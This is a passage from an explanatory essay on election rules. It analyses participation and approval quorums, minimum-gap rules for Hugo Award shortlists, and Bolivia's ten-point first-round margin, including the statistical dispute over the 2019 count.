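The bottom row is unrealistic because the example assumes that nobody votes without a campaign. Italy's quorum is 50 percent, and 14 million people voted there in 2025. Herrera and Mattozzi note that both parties can keep campaigning under a quorum above half if some people vote without a campaign.

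Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*, compared all the referendums held from 1970 to 2007 in the countries then in the European Union. They found that a participation quorum increased abstention by more than ten percentage points. Their later paper with Vanberg reports that they found no such effect for approval quorums. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the rule from other differences between countries. Italy voted on seven repeals in 1997 and seven more in 2000, so Italian voters' habits may account for part of the difference.

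### Comparing the two quorums

Maniquet and Morelli prove that an approval quorum does better than a participation quorum set at the same percentage, even for someone who cares about participation. When voters act strategically, the approval quorum gives the result that person would want across a wider range of electorates. This still holds in their model when some voters don't know which outcome is better for them.

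Part of the advantage comes from an error that is the opposite of the Italian one. Suppose the participation quorum is 25 out of 100 voters, with 30 supporters and 40 opponents. If all the opponents stay home because they expect turnout to fall short, the measure passes 30 to 0 although more people oppose it. Maniquet and Morelli think this mistake is most plausible when support is only slightly above the quorum.

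This can't happen with a 50 percent quorum, because supporters who can meet it alone are already a majority. At that level the theorem gives the approval quorum no strict advantage. In the example with 35 supporters and 20 opponents, the approval quorum works because it is only 30. An approval quorum of 50 percent would always block the measure, while a participation quorum of 50 percent would let it pass if the opponents voted. Maniquet and Morelli treat both 50 percent rules as failing in this case, because they require a rule to give the right result in every stable outcome. Italy would therefore gain little by switching to an approval quorum if it kept the 50 percent threshold.

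Herrera and Mattozzi disagree with Maniquet and Morelli about whether the type of quorum matters. They report that their analysis also holds for approval quorums. A party that expects the other side to fall short has little reason to spend money on its own voters under either rule. Maniquet and Morelli reply that the type matters only when individuals decide for themselves whether to vote.

Laboratory experiments have tested the individual version. *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2015) found that both types of quorum reduced participation, the approval quorum by less. The 2019 experiment added a small reward for voting, to represent people who vote out of civic duty. In it, 216 students at Heidelberg University voted in groups of nine over 48 rounds. In each round the computer assigned every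 student to the side of change or of the status quo and gave each a random cost of voting. Members of the winning side earned money.

The researchers also tested a rejection quorum, under which a measure fails if a set number of people vote against it, even if more people vote for it. The table shows how often the status quo would win, given how the students behaved.

| Supporters of the status quo and of change | No quorum | Participation quorum of 4 | Approval quorum of 3 | Rejection quorum of 4 |
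|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 89% | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| 5 and 4 | 66% | 61% | 70% | 81% |
| 4 and 5 | 34% | 38% | 38% | 52% |
| 3 and 6 | 11% | 22% | 15% | 20% |

The participation quorum raised the chance of the result that the majority opposed in every row. When students expected a narrow majority for change, status quo supporters had a 46 percent chance of voting without a quorum, 25 percent with a participation quorum and 43 percent with an approval quorum.

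The experiment shows that people can work out the incentive to stay home for themselves. But it was small and had no parties telling people to abstain, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a national vote.

The approval quorum also had a drawback, because it increased the status quo's chances by 4 points in every row, including those where most of the group wanted change. This supports the objection that approval quorums favor the status quo. A measure with 29 yes votes and 5 no votes fails an approval quorum of 30, so the people who stayed home decide the matter without expressing an opinion. The bias depends heavily on where the quorum is set. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues report that approval quorums are commonly between 25 and 40 percent of the electorate. Going by the Italian table, a 30 percent approval quorum would have let the 1990 and 1999 repeals pass and blocked those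 of 2005 and 2025. But opponents would then have had a reason to vote, so some results might have been different.

If the aim is to protect the status quo, Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues prefer the rejection quorum, which rewards opponents for turning out. They prefer the approval quorum for preventing a small group from deciding while changing voters' behavior as little as possible.

### Several candidates

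Suppose the 100 people are choosing between two candidates on approval ballots, and the incumbent stays in office if the vote fails. Thirty mark only A, 20 mark only B, and five mark both, so A gets 35 approvals and B gets 25.

With a participation quorum of 50, six of B's supporters can void the election by staying home. They gain if they prefer the incumbent to A, and they lose nothing by not voting for B, who would have lost anyway. Anyone who prefers A to the incumbent should vote, including B's supporters whose second choice is A.

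With an approval quorum of 30, A wins whether or not B's supporters vote, so they can no longer gain by staying home. But the five people who marked both candidates can still affect whether A qualifies. If the quorum were 32, four of them could stop A by marking only B. They would have reason to do so only if they prefer the incumbent to A, or expect a new vote in which B would do better. A Security Council member who withholds approval from a tolerable candidate faces the same choice.

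Adding an approval threshold to a participation quorum can bring back the Italian paradox, even without a "no" box. Suppose the rules require at least 50 ballots and approval on at least half of them, and 49 people have voted, 26 of them for A. The election is void. If one, two or three opponents now cast blank ballots, the quorum is met and A wins with 50 to 52 percent. If four do, A's share falls to 49.1 percent and A loses. Opponents therefore do better to stay home unless at least four of them vote.

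Approval ballots can also decide which of several proposals to accept, with no limit on the number of winners. If one participation quorum covers the whole ballot, a person who supports one proposal and opposes another can't vote for the first without adding to the turnout that the second needs. Separate approval quorums avoid this, because approving one proposal doesn't add to the total for any other.

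## Hugo Award shortlists: a minimum gap in approvals

A threshold or quorum separates success from failure at a fixed number. A gap rule instead draws the line where approval scores drop sharply, so that candidates with nearly equal scores end up on the same side. Lackner and Maly studied gap rules and tested them on nominations for the Hugo Awards, the annual science fiction prizes.

Members of the World Science Fiction Society (WSFS) vote on the Hugos, and anyone can join by paying dues to that year's Worldcon convention. For the 2026 awards, members cast 1,488 nominating ballots for 4,299 works and people in 21 categories, according to Uncanny Magazine's *2026 Hugo, Lodestar & Astounding Award Finalists* (2026). Under the *Constitution of the World Science Fiction Society* (2024), each member may nominate up to five works per category, all with equal weight, so a nominating ballot is an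 approval ballot with a cap. Six works per category normally become finalists. Members then rank the finalists on a second ballot, counted by instant runoff.

The second ballot also lists "No Award". The instant-runoff winner must beat it head to head, or nobody gets the prize. The 2012 constitution (WSFS, 2012) also had a participation quorum, under which there was no award in a category if fewer than 25 percent of the final ballots included a vote in it. Ballots with No Award in first place didn't count toward the 25 percent, so opponents could vote without helping to meet the quorum, unlike opponents of a repeal in Italy. The 2024 constitution no longer has this quorum.

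### The 5 percent minimum

Before 2017, the five works with the most nominations became finalists, along with any that tied for fifth place. All but the top three also needed nominations on at least 5 percent of the ballots that named anything in their category. Unlike at the Hall of Fame, blank ballots therefore didn't raise the number of nominations required.

In 2013, 662 people nominated short stories (Gizmodo, *The Nominees for the 2013 Hugo Awards Have Been Announced*, 2013), so a story needed 34 nominations. Only three stories became finalists (The Hugo Awards, *2013 Hugo Awards*, 2013), and because of the exception, some of them may have had fewer than 34. In 2014, there were 865 ballots and four finalists (*Announcing the 2014 Hugo Award Nominees*, 2014).

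Morgan, in *The Five Percent Rule*, traces the 5 percent minimum to about 1980 and defends it as a way to ensure that finalists have reasonable support. In 2007, only 214 people nominated short stories, so the minimum was 11. All five finalists met it, but the next 11 stories had between 9 and 14 nominations each, so a single vote could decide whether several stories tied for fifth place. Morgan suggests changing the minimum to 5 percent or 30 votes, whichever is lower.

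One defender of the rule, replying to readers of Morgan's post, argued that anyone who wanted to change it had to show that works below 5 percent were more than "statistical noise". But noise affects works on both sides of the line, so a story with 34 nominations is not clearly better than one with 33.

In 2015, members proposed repealing the minimum, arguing that short lists deprived voters of a full choice (WSFS 2015). The repeal took effect in 2017, according to The Hugo Awards' *The Voting System*.

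### Slates and the new count

The other change in 2017 was a response to two campaigns, the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies, whose slates of recommended works had taken most of the places on recent ballots (File 770's *Will E Pluribus Hugo Survive Re-Ratification?* (2022)). A slate is effective because other nominators spread their votes widely. In the 2025 best novel contest, 1,078 people nominated 554 different works, and the six finalists had between 90 and 157 nominations each, according to Uncanny Magazine (2025). If another 158 people had all nominated the same five novels, those novels would have taken every place under the old count, with 13 percent of the ballots.

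The new count, E Pluribus Hugo, gives each ballot one point, divided equally among the works it names. Officials find the two works with the fewest points and eliminate whichever of them has fewer nominations. They then divide the points again among the remaining works and repeat the process until six are left.

This example has 80 ballots and a three-place shortlist. Of the 25 slate voters, 21 nominate S1, S2 and S3, two nominate S1 and S2, and two nominate only S1. Each of the other voters nominates one work.

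| Work | Nominations | Points, round 1 | Points, round 2 | Points, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 25 | 10 | 13.5 | 25 |
| S2 | 23 | 8 | 11.5 | out |
| S3 | 21 | 7 | out | |
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| C | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

The slate would have taken all three places under the old count. Under the new one, S3, S2 and C are eliminated in that order, leaving S1, A and B as finalists. The slate gets a third of the places with 31 percent of the ballots. If all 25 slate voters had nominated the same three works, those works would have tied on both points and nominations, and the tie rule would have eliminated all three at once. A bloc therefore does better if its members' ballots differ slightly.

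*A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* (Quinn and Schneier, 2016) describes the method as a way to reduce the power of minority blocs, although the method does not remove that power. According to *Analyzing EPH* (Schneier, 2016), if the method had been used in 2015, the slates would have had one fewer finalist in each of six categories and two fewer in each of two others. Every category would have had at least one finalist from outside the slates.

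The members ratified the method in 2016, adding a clause that lets each year's business meeting suspend it (*Worldcon WSFS Business Meeting 3 Summary* (2016)). Officials still used it in 2025, according to Seattle Worldcon 2025's *General Voting Information* (2025). Another proposal would have cut each member's nominations to four and raised the number of finalists to six, but the current rules include only the increase in finalists.

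### Cutting the list at a gap

Under either count, one nomination can separate the last finalist from the first work to miss out. Lackner and Maly ask where a shortlist should end if small differences in approval may be noise. They point out that if voters' judgment were perfect, the work with the most approvals would be the best and no second round would be needed.

In their example, ten voters give eight candidates 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 3 and 0 approvals. A 50 percent threshold that requires more than five approvals selects the first five. Cutting at the largest gap gives the same list. The drops from 6 to 3 and from 3 to 0 are equally large, and the rule cuts at the one higher in the ranking.

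A third rule ends the shortlist at the first gap in approvals of at least a given size. With a minimum gap of 2, the list ends after the fourth candidate, because the drop from 8 to 6 is the first that large. The candidate with six approvals is left out despite having the support of most voters. If no gap is large enough, all candidates are shortlisted.

### How large a gap chance can produce

Lackner and Maly suggest choosing the minimum gap based on how often chance alone would produce a gap that size. Suppose two candidates are equally good, and each of n voters approves each candidate with probability q, independently of all other approvals. Their scores will usually still differ, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(2nq(1 − q)). This is largest when q is 1/2, which gives about 7 for 100 voters.

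For 100 voters, they say a gap of 5 keeps the probability of separating two equally good candidates below 0.5, and a gap of 12 keeps it below 0.1. These figures are approximate. If half the voters approve of each candidate, the exact probabilities are 0.52 and 0.104, so staying below 0.5 and 0.1 would require gaps of 6 and 13.

The minimum gap can be smaller for less popular candidates. In 2007, the short stories just below the finalists were each nominated on about 6 percent of the 214 ballots. Two equally good stories at that level would differ by five or more nominations about 36 percent of the time, so the votes were weak evidence that a story with 14 nominations was better than one with 9.

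### When stability conflicts with unanimity

Lackner and Maly prove that stability (never separating scores closer than the minimum gap) can conflict with two other requirements, that a rule include any candidate everyone approves and exclude any candidate nobody approves. A rule can always meet all three requirements if there are more voters than

(gap − 1) × (candidates − 1)

With fewer voters, every gap between consecutive scores can be smaller than the minimum. Suppose ten voters give six candidates scores of 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the minimum gap is 3. A stable rule can't separate any candidate from the next, so it must either accept all six, including one nobody approved, or reject all six, including one everyone approved.

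With 100 voters, a gap of 5 is safe for up to 25 candidates and a gap of 12 for up to 10. The 2025 best novel ballots, with 1,078 voters and 554 nominees, would guarantee a gap of only 2. Unanimous approval is unrealistic in that category, but the formula shows that a long list of candidates leaves little room for large gaps.

### Simulations and the Hugo data

Lackner and Maly simulated elections with 100 voters and 30 candidates. Each candidate had a true quality between 0 and 1, usually around 0.75, which was also the probability that a voter would approve that candidate. In one set of simulations, they added noise by moving every probability toward 0.5. In the other, some voters were biased against about half the candidates, always including the best one, and were only half as likely to approve them. They ran 1,000 elections at each level of noise or bias and recorded how often the best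 candidate made the shortlist and how long the shortlist was.

Cutting at the first gap of 5 was the only rule whose lists grew substantially as noise increased. This is useful because a longer list is more likely to include the best candidate when voters are less reliable. With a 50 percent threshold, lists were long when voters judged well and became shorter as noise increased, though they usually still included the best candidate until the noise was severe. A list of the top four, plus ties, included the best candidate far more often than a list of only the top scorer.

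None of the rules produced longer lists as bias increased. Biased voters lower a good candidate's score, and the totals don't show why. Lackner and Maly found that only rules with a fixed length, extended for ties, suit this case, because a disadvantaged candidate may still finish in the top few.

They then applied the rules to 78 Hugo contests from 2018 to 2021 and checked whether each list included the eventual winner.

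| Rule | Average length of list | Contests with the winner on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Top seven, plus ties | 7.205 | 78 of 78 |
| Same, but cut earlier at a gap of 27 to 30% of voters | 7.051 | 78 of 78 |
| Top six, plus ties | 6.090 | 77 of 78 |
| Same, but cut earlier at a gap of 27 to 30% of voters | 5.962 | 77 of 78 |

The minimum gap has little effect here. It removed 12 places from the top-seven lists across all 78 contests, the same total as if it had cut two lists from seven works to one and left the rest unchanged. The winner was still on every list, so in that case the clear leaders of those two contests would have gone on to win. In the 2025 contest for best novel, the leader was nominated on less than 15 percent of the ballots, so a gap of 27 percent was impossible. Lackner and Maly also chose the gap after seeing how different sizes performed on the same contests, so the result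 may not hold in other years.

The Hugo data can't show whether a work that missed the real shortlist would have won. Every winner was among the seven most nominated works because E Pluribus Hugo had already chosen the finalists. Three winners were seventh by nominations, but two of them must have tied for sixth, since the top-six rule left out only one winner.

Lackner and Maly recommend a fixed length when the size of the list matters or when organizers don't fully trust voters' judgment. They prefer a maximum length, with an earlier cut where there is a large gap in approvals, if voters are good judges. They recommend a threshold when a candidate's success shouldn't depend on the other candidates, as at the Hall of Fame. On the Hugo data, a threshold set as a share of the highest score worked better than one set as a share of the voters, because the leading work's support varied widely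 between categories.

None of this accounts for strategic voting. Gap rules are a poor defense against slates, because works on the same slate have similar scores and tend to fall on the same side of the gap.

### From a shortlist to a single winner

If two candidates are too close to separate, a shortlist can include both, but only one can win a single office. A single-office election with a minimum margin therefore needs a fallback, which may be used often.

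Suppose 1,000 voters each approve A with probability 0.52 and B with probability 0.50, so A is slightly better. If the higher score always wins, B wins about 18 percent of the time. With a minimum margin of 37 votes, B wins outright less than 1 percent of the time, but A wins only 23 percent of the time, and the other 76 percent go to the fallback. The margin is worthwhile only if the fallback is easy to run and gives better information than the first vote, as a runoff with more time to consider two candidates might.

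A minimum margin also creates a new cutoff where one vote matters, since a lead of 37 wins and a lead of 36 does not. But less is at stake there, because missing the cutoff leads to a second vote instead of defeat.

A minimum gap could also be used to choose who enters a runoff. Suppose A has 540 approvals, B has 530, C has 525 and D has 120, and the minimum gap is again 37. A's ten-vote lead over B is too small to settle the election, yet a top-two runoff would exclude C for being five votes behind B. Cutting at the first gap of at least 37 would instead send A, B and C to the next round.

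The chance-based calculation also shows how a margin should change with the number of voters. The table uses the same approximation as before, for two equally good candidates whom half the voters approve.

| Voters | Gap that chance exceeds half the time | Gap that chance exceeds one time in ten | Second gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 37 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 48 | 117 | 1.2 |
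| 1,000,000 | 477 | 1,164 | 0.12 |

The gap grows with the square root of the number of voters, so it is a smaller percentage of a larger electorate. A fixed percentage margin that suits a committee of 100 is about a hundred times too large for a million voters.

The calculation assumes that a voter's marks for the two candidates are independent. A better test is possible in the 1,000-ballot example, where A has 540 approvals, B has 500, and 560 people marked exactly one of the two. If each of those 560 had chosen by tossing a coin, one candidate would have led by 40 or more about 10 percent of the time. A's 4-point lead therefore roughly meets a one-in-ten standard but fails a 5-point minimum, which is somewhat stricter.

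This reasoning suits voters who are judging quality, such as people nominating novels. When voters are expressing their own interests, a lead of one vote is a real difference in support and is harder to dismiss as noise. Even if each vote is partly random, that could justify only a tiny margin in a national election, so a ten-point requirement must serve another purpose.

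## Bolivia's presidential elections: a minimum lead of ten points

Bolivia's ten-point requirement helps decide whether a presidential election needs a second round. Under the constitution, reproduced in International IDEA's *Electoral system for the president*, a candidate wins in the first round with 50 percent plus one of the valid votes, or with at least 40 percent and a lead of at least ten percentage points over the runner-up. Otherwise the top two candidates go to a runoff, which has no minimum margin.

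Bolivians vote for one candidate, so their elections illustrate minimum margins but not approval voting. The percentages are shares of valid votes, which exclude blank and spoiled ballots. Officials interpret the required "ten percent" lead as ten percentage points. If it meant ten percent more votes than the runner-up, the winner in 2019 would have needed only 40.2 percent to meet the margin over a rival with 36.5 percent, and his lead would not have been disputed.

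### October 2019

President Evo Morales was seeking a fourth term. Voters had refused to lift the term limits in a 2016 referendum, but the Constitutional Court let him run anyway. According to the EU Election Expert Mission's *Bolivia 2019 Final Report*, 68 percent of Bolivians polled before the election feared fraud. Morales's main opponent was Carlos Mesa, a former president.

The electoral tribunal ran a quick count alongside the slower official one. A worker at each polling station photographed the tally sheet and typed its totals into a phone app, and operators at a central office checked the totals against the photograph before adding the sheet to the count. The tribunal had originally planned to stop publishing at about 80 percent of the count, and the EU experts had warned that this would mislead people if the result was close.

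| Count | Morales | Mesa | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick count, October 20, with 83.8% of tally sheets | 45.71% | 37.84% | 7.87 points |
| Quick count, final figures | 46.85% | 36.74% | 10.11 points |
| Official result, October 25 | 47.08% | 36.51% | 10.57 points |

The first line meant a runoff, and the other two a win for Morales. After releasing the first figures, the tribunal published nothing for almost 24 hours and gave contradictory reasons for the gap. Prosecutors working with international experts later traced the interruption to a series of technical errors, according to *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2024).

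If the tally sheets all recorded similar numbers of votes, Morales needed to lead by about 21 points on the remaining 16 percent of them to reach a ten-point lead overall. He led by about 25 points on those sheets, and the dispute was over whether that lead was believable.

On October 23 the Organization of American States (OAS), which had observers in the country, recommended a runoff whatever the final figures were, and the EU agreed the next day. A runoff would have let voters decide the election without anyone having to prove or disprove fraud. But the opposition was beginning to demand a new election, and protesters and government supporters clashed across the country.

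The government invited the OAS to audit the count. On November 10 the OAS announced that the election should be annulled. Morales agreed to a new one but resigned the same day, after the head of the armed forces suggested that he step down, and then left for Mexico. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights had counted 25 deaths by the time the EU experts finished their report. Luis Arce, Morales's former economy minister, won the new election in October 2020 with 55.1 percent, a majority, so he did not need a ten-point lead.

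### The argument over the late votes

The OAS based part of its case on when Morales gained votes. Its preliminary report showed his share jumping between the last tally sheets checked before the overnight pause and the first checked afterwards. Its final report instead placed the jump at the point where operators had checked 95 percent of the sheets, and attributed his first-round win to "a massive and unexplainable surge in the final 5%".

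*Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2022) reanalyzed the data. The researchers expected Morales's share to rise during the evening even in an honest count. Bolivia picks its poll workers by lot from the voters at each table. Workers with less schooling take slightly longer to count and fill in the sheets, and voters with less schooling favored Morales. Small delays mattered because nearly all tables reported within four and a half hours, so ten minutes could move a table from the 36th percentile to the 46th. Morales's average lead at a table rose from near zero among the first to report to about 40 points among the last, and most of that rise disappeared when they controlled for education, region and how rural the area was.

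The jump at the pause was real, but the order in which operators checked the sheets explains it. They drew sheets at random from those that had arrived. Suppose a candidate's share rises steadily from 10 percent on the first of 100 sheets to 60 percent on the last, and operators check the first 50 as they come in. The 50th sheet shows about 35 percent. If the other 50 arrive overnight and operators draw from them at random, the next sheet shows about 48 percent on average.

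The jump at 95 percent appeared because the OAS drew its trend line by averaging each sheet with its neighbors. Where a trend is rising, the sheets just before a cutoff are all lower and the sheets just after it are all higher, so averaging each side separately creates a gap even in smooth data. When Idrobo and colleagues fitted short straight lines instead, the gap disappeared. Their formal estimate of the jump was 2.7 points, with an uncertainty range of −4.4 to 7.3. The OAS had also reported a sharp rise at the end of the official count, but its analysts had sorted the times alphabetically, which put 7:01 p.m. directly after 7:01 a.m.

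Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic. Here's why* defends the OAS by comparing Morales's average support before and after the 95 percent point in the six departments with sheets still to report. But the two averages will differ wherever his share was rising steadily. CEPR's *Preliminary Analysis of the Findings of the Final Report* had already argued that the late sheets came disproportionately from places that favored Morales in the first 84 percent.

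In 2024 the economists Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover compared the 2019 results with those of the 2016 referendum. They estimated that fraud had added 2.88 points to Morales's lead, and that without it he would have led by 7.7 points and faced a runoff. They also found a jump in the 2019 votes at the point where 95 percent of the sheets had arrived. They put its size at 0.54 points of the national vote in one version of the estimate and 0.69 in another, and only the larger figure exceeds the 0.57 points by which Morales cleared the ten-point line. Idrobo and colleagues reply that two elections three years apart need not follow the same trend through the evening, and that the 2016 votes jump at the same point, although Escobari and Hoover treat that referendum as clean.

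I find the case against the OAS's statistics convincing, but it doesn't prove the count was honest, and Idrobo and colleagues don't claim that it does. Two independent quick counts put Morales's lead at 4.5 and 5.3 points, though a sample avoids the bias of an early count only if it includes the slow rural tables in the right proportion. The EU experts found 105 polling stations where every vote went to Morales, 45 with 100 percent turnout, and various tally sheets that officials should have annulled but did not. The 105 stations are 0.3 percent of the total. If they were of average size and somebody had invented every vote in them, removing them would still leave a lead of about 10.3 points. Mebane (2019) used a statistical model of fraud and also concluded that fraudulent votes had not decided the result.

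Under this rule, very small errors could change the outcome. Switching one valid vote in 350 from Mesa to Morales would have been enough to create Morales's surplus of 0.57 points over the required lead. Bolivian law didn't provide for a recount. Confirming such a narrow pass at a 5 percent risk limit would take a random sample of about 150,000 ballots.

### August and October 2025

The first runoff under these rules came six years later. In the first round, on August 17, 2025, Rodrigo Paz received 32.06 percent and Jorge Quiroga 26.70, according to Velasco Guachalla's *Shifting Political Cycles* (2026). Paz won the October 19 runoff with 54.96 percent to Quiroga's 45.04, according to the Tribunal Supremo Electoral's *Publicación de resultados* (2025). Velasco Guachalla reports that parties across the political spectrum accepted the results of both rounds.

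The calm is weak evidence about the effect of the margin itself, because no candidate reached 40 percent and the lead was therefore irrelevant. The election didn't test whether people would trust a count that put the lead at 9.9 or 10.1 points.

The 2025 vote shows why it matters whether percentages are based on valid votes or all ballots. Courts had barred Morales from running, and he asked his supporters to spoil their ballots. Spoiled ballots made up 19.6 percent of the total, about four times the usual share. Because these don't count as valid votes, they made a first-round win easier. Even ignoring blank ballots, 40 percent of the valid votes was only 32 percent of all ballots, and a ten-point lead was only 8 points of all ballots. In 2019, when 5 percent of ballots were blank or spoiled, Morales led by 10.57 points of valid votes and about 10.04 points of all ballots, so he would have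 won on either basis, though only barely on the basis of all ballots.

### Why require a lead

Under plurality rule, a candidate whom most voters strongly oppose can become president. The *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe* calls this the "plurality trap". Holding a runoff when nobody wins a majority avoids it, but weakens the pressure on parties to agree on a candidate beforehand, because second place is enough to stay in the race. Several countries use a compromise between the two. Lijphart (2012) notes that a plurality is enough to win if it exceeds 45 percent in Argentina or 40 percent in Costa Rica.

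The political scientists Matthew Shugart and Rein Taagepera argued for a compromise of this kind in *Plurality versus Majority Election of Presidents* (1994). Under their "double complement rule", the leader wins outright if the runner-up falls short of half the votes by more than twice as much as the leader does. In symbols, with the two shares as v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub>, the condition is

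50 − v<sub>2</sub> > 2(50 − v<sub>1</sub>)

which is the same as v<sub>1</sub> − v<sub>2</sub> > 50 − v<sub>1</sub>. The lead must be larger than the leader's own shortfall from a majority. The rule has a natural meaning if everyone votes again in the runoff. The two shortfalls add up to the votes of all the other candidates, so the runner-up could win only by taking more than two-thirds of those votes.

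The table compares this with Bolivia's fixed ten points. The last column describes a runner-up who is exactly ten points behind.

| Leader's share | Lead required in Bolivia | Lead required by the double complement rule | Share of the other candidates' votes the runner-up would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 points | more than 10 | 67% |
| 45% | 10 points | more than 5 | 75% |
| 47.08% (Morales, 2019) | 10 points | more than 2.92 | 82% |
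| 49% | 10 points | more than 1 | 92% |

Bolivia's rule and the double complement rule both require a ten-point lead when the leader has 40 percent. As the leader approaches a majority, the double complement rule requires a smaller lead, while Bolivia's still requires ten points until the leader passes 50 percent, when it requires none. Under the double complement rule, Morales would already have won on the interrupted quick count, where he led by 7.87 points and needed 4.29. The late votes would not have decided the outcome, although the two independent counts would still have pointed to a runoff.

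A large lead doesn't guarantee that the leader would win a runoff. Oscar Ortiz, who finished fourth with 4.24 percent, said he would back Mesa, and Chi Hyun Chung, who had 8.78 percent, said he would negotiate with him. Their votes and Mesa's add up to 49.53 percent, so either candidate could have won a runoff.

The margin is also supposed to encourage opposition parties to unite early, since a leader with 40 percent can win against a divided field. That didn't work in 2019, when Mesa asked Ortiz to withdraw and Ortiz refused. If about one in seven of Ortiz's voters had chosen Mesa instead, Morales's lead would have been below ten points. The EU experts point out that the rules for electing the legislature, which Bolivians choose on the same day, discourage alliances in the presidential race.

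### Majorities defined by a difference of votes

José Luis García-Lapresta and Bonifacio Llamazares studied the general idea in *Majority Decisions Based on Difference of Votes* (2001). Suppose p voters prefer x to y and q prefer y to x. For a fixed number k, x wins if p − q is greater than k, y wins if q − p is greater than k, and otherwise the vote is undecided. The rule is simple majority when k is 0 and requires unanimity when k is one less than the number of voters.

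Llamazares (2006) and Nicolas Houy (2007) later worked out which properties single out these rules. One is cancellation, which requires the result to stay the same if one supporter of x and one supporter of y both become indifferent. In the 1,000-ballot example, 300 voters marked A and not B, and 260 marked B and not A. Cancelling 260 from each side leaves 40 for A and none for B. A rule that treats voters alike and satisfies cancellation must give both cases the same result, so it can depend only on the difference. If it also treats the options alike, and additional support never hurts an option, the only remaining choice is how large the difference must be.

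Bolivia's rule fails this test because it measures the lead as a share of valid votes. Suppose the leader is 9.9 points ahead. If 1 percent of all voters spoil their ballots instead of voting for the leader, and another 1 percent do so instead of voting for the runner-up, the lead in votes is unchanged. But it is now 10.1 percent of the valid votes, so there is no runoff. The lead as a share of all ballots cast, including blank and spoiled ones, would not change.

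With more than two candidates, the first may be too close to the second to decide, and the second too close to the third, while the first still beats the third. This happens if k is 50 and the scores are 540, 500 and 470. A rule must therefore specify which pairs count, and Bolivia's compares only the top two candidates.

### Ten points on approval ballots

Bolivia's wording would elect A at once if it were used with approval ballots, because A has 540 approvals from 1,000 voters. Exempting a majority winner from the margin is safe on a choose-one ballot, where only one candidate can have a majority, but on approval ballots B could have 539 approvals and A would still win without a second round. Rule-writers who want a minimum lead should apply it to every winner, regardless of approval share.

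An approval-voting version of Bolivia's rule should define the lead as a percentage of ballots, because a lead measured as a share of all marks shrinks whenever voters mark more of the other candidates. The term "valid votes" could mean either ballots or marks.

A minimum margin also brings back a mild form of the spoiler effect. Suppose B had only 430 approvals, so that A passed a ten-point minimum with a lead of 110 ballots. Now suppose a new candidate, E, joins the race and receives 450 approvals from people who leave their other marks unchanged. A still has 540 approvals but now leads by only 90 ballots, and must face a runoff. Any score for E from 441 up would deny A the outright win. Under a 50 percent approval threshold, E could change the result only by matching or passing A's score, because A's 540 approvals would still qualify.

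Bolivians can vote for only one presidential candidate, so an extra candidate can increase the leader's margin over the runner-up. Ortiz may have spared Morales a runoff by taking votes that would otherwise have gone to Mesa. With approval ballots, Ortiz's supporters could have voted for Mesa too.

The same change makes second marks riskier. In the original example, with B at 500, B overtakes A only if at least 41 of A's supporters also mark B. With a minimum lead of 3 points, 11 are enough to force a runoff, which B would win if people voted as they ranked. FairVote's objection to second marks therefore applies after fewer of them when there is a minimum margin.

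### What happens when the lead is too small

The harm a new candidate like E can do depends on the fallback. With a runoff, A can still win, and the runoff settles the election as long as it has no minimum margin of its own. Paz won the 2025 runoff by 9.9 points, so a ten-point minimum in that round would have left Bolivia without a president.

A new vote under the same rule may repeat the problem. If the minimum is 5 points in the example, A is ten ballots short. Ten of the 240 people who marked both A and B could elect A by dropping B the second time, while those who prefer B have the same reason to drop A. Both sides would learn to cast bullet votes, and the new totals would be less informative than the old ones. A new vote can also take a long time to hold. Bolivia waited a year for one after the 2019 result collapsed.

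If the fallback is the status quo, E is a spoiler in the full sense, because E's entry takes the office from A and leaves it with the incumbent. Incumbents would gain from two strong challengers, and their supporters could mark whichever challenger was in second place to narrow the gap. An incumbent who is also a candidate would gain even more. In Bolivia in 2019, this rule would have kept Morales in office even if his lead had stayed at 7.87 points.
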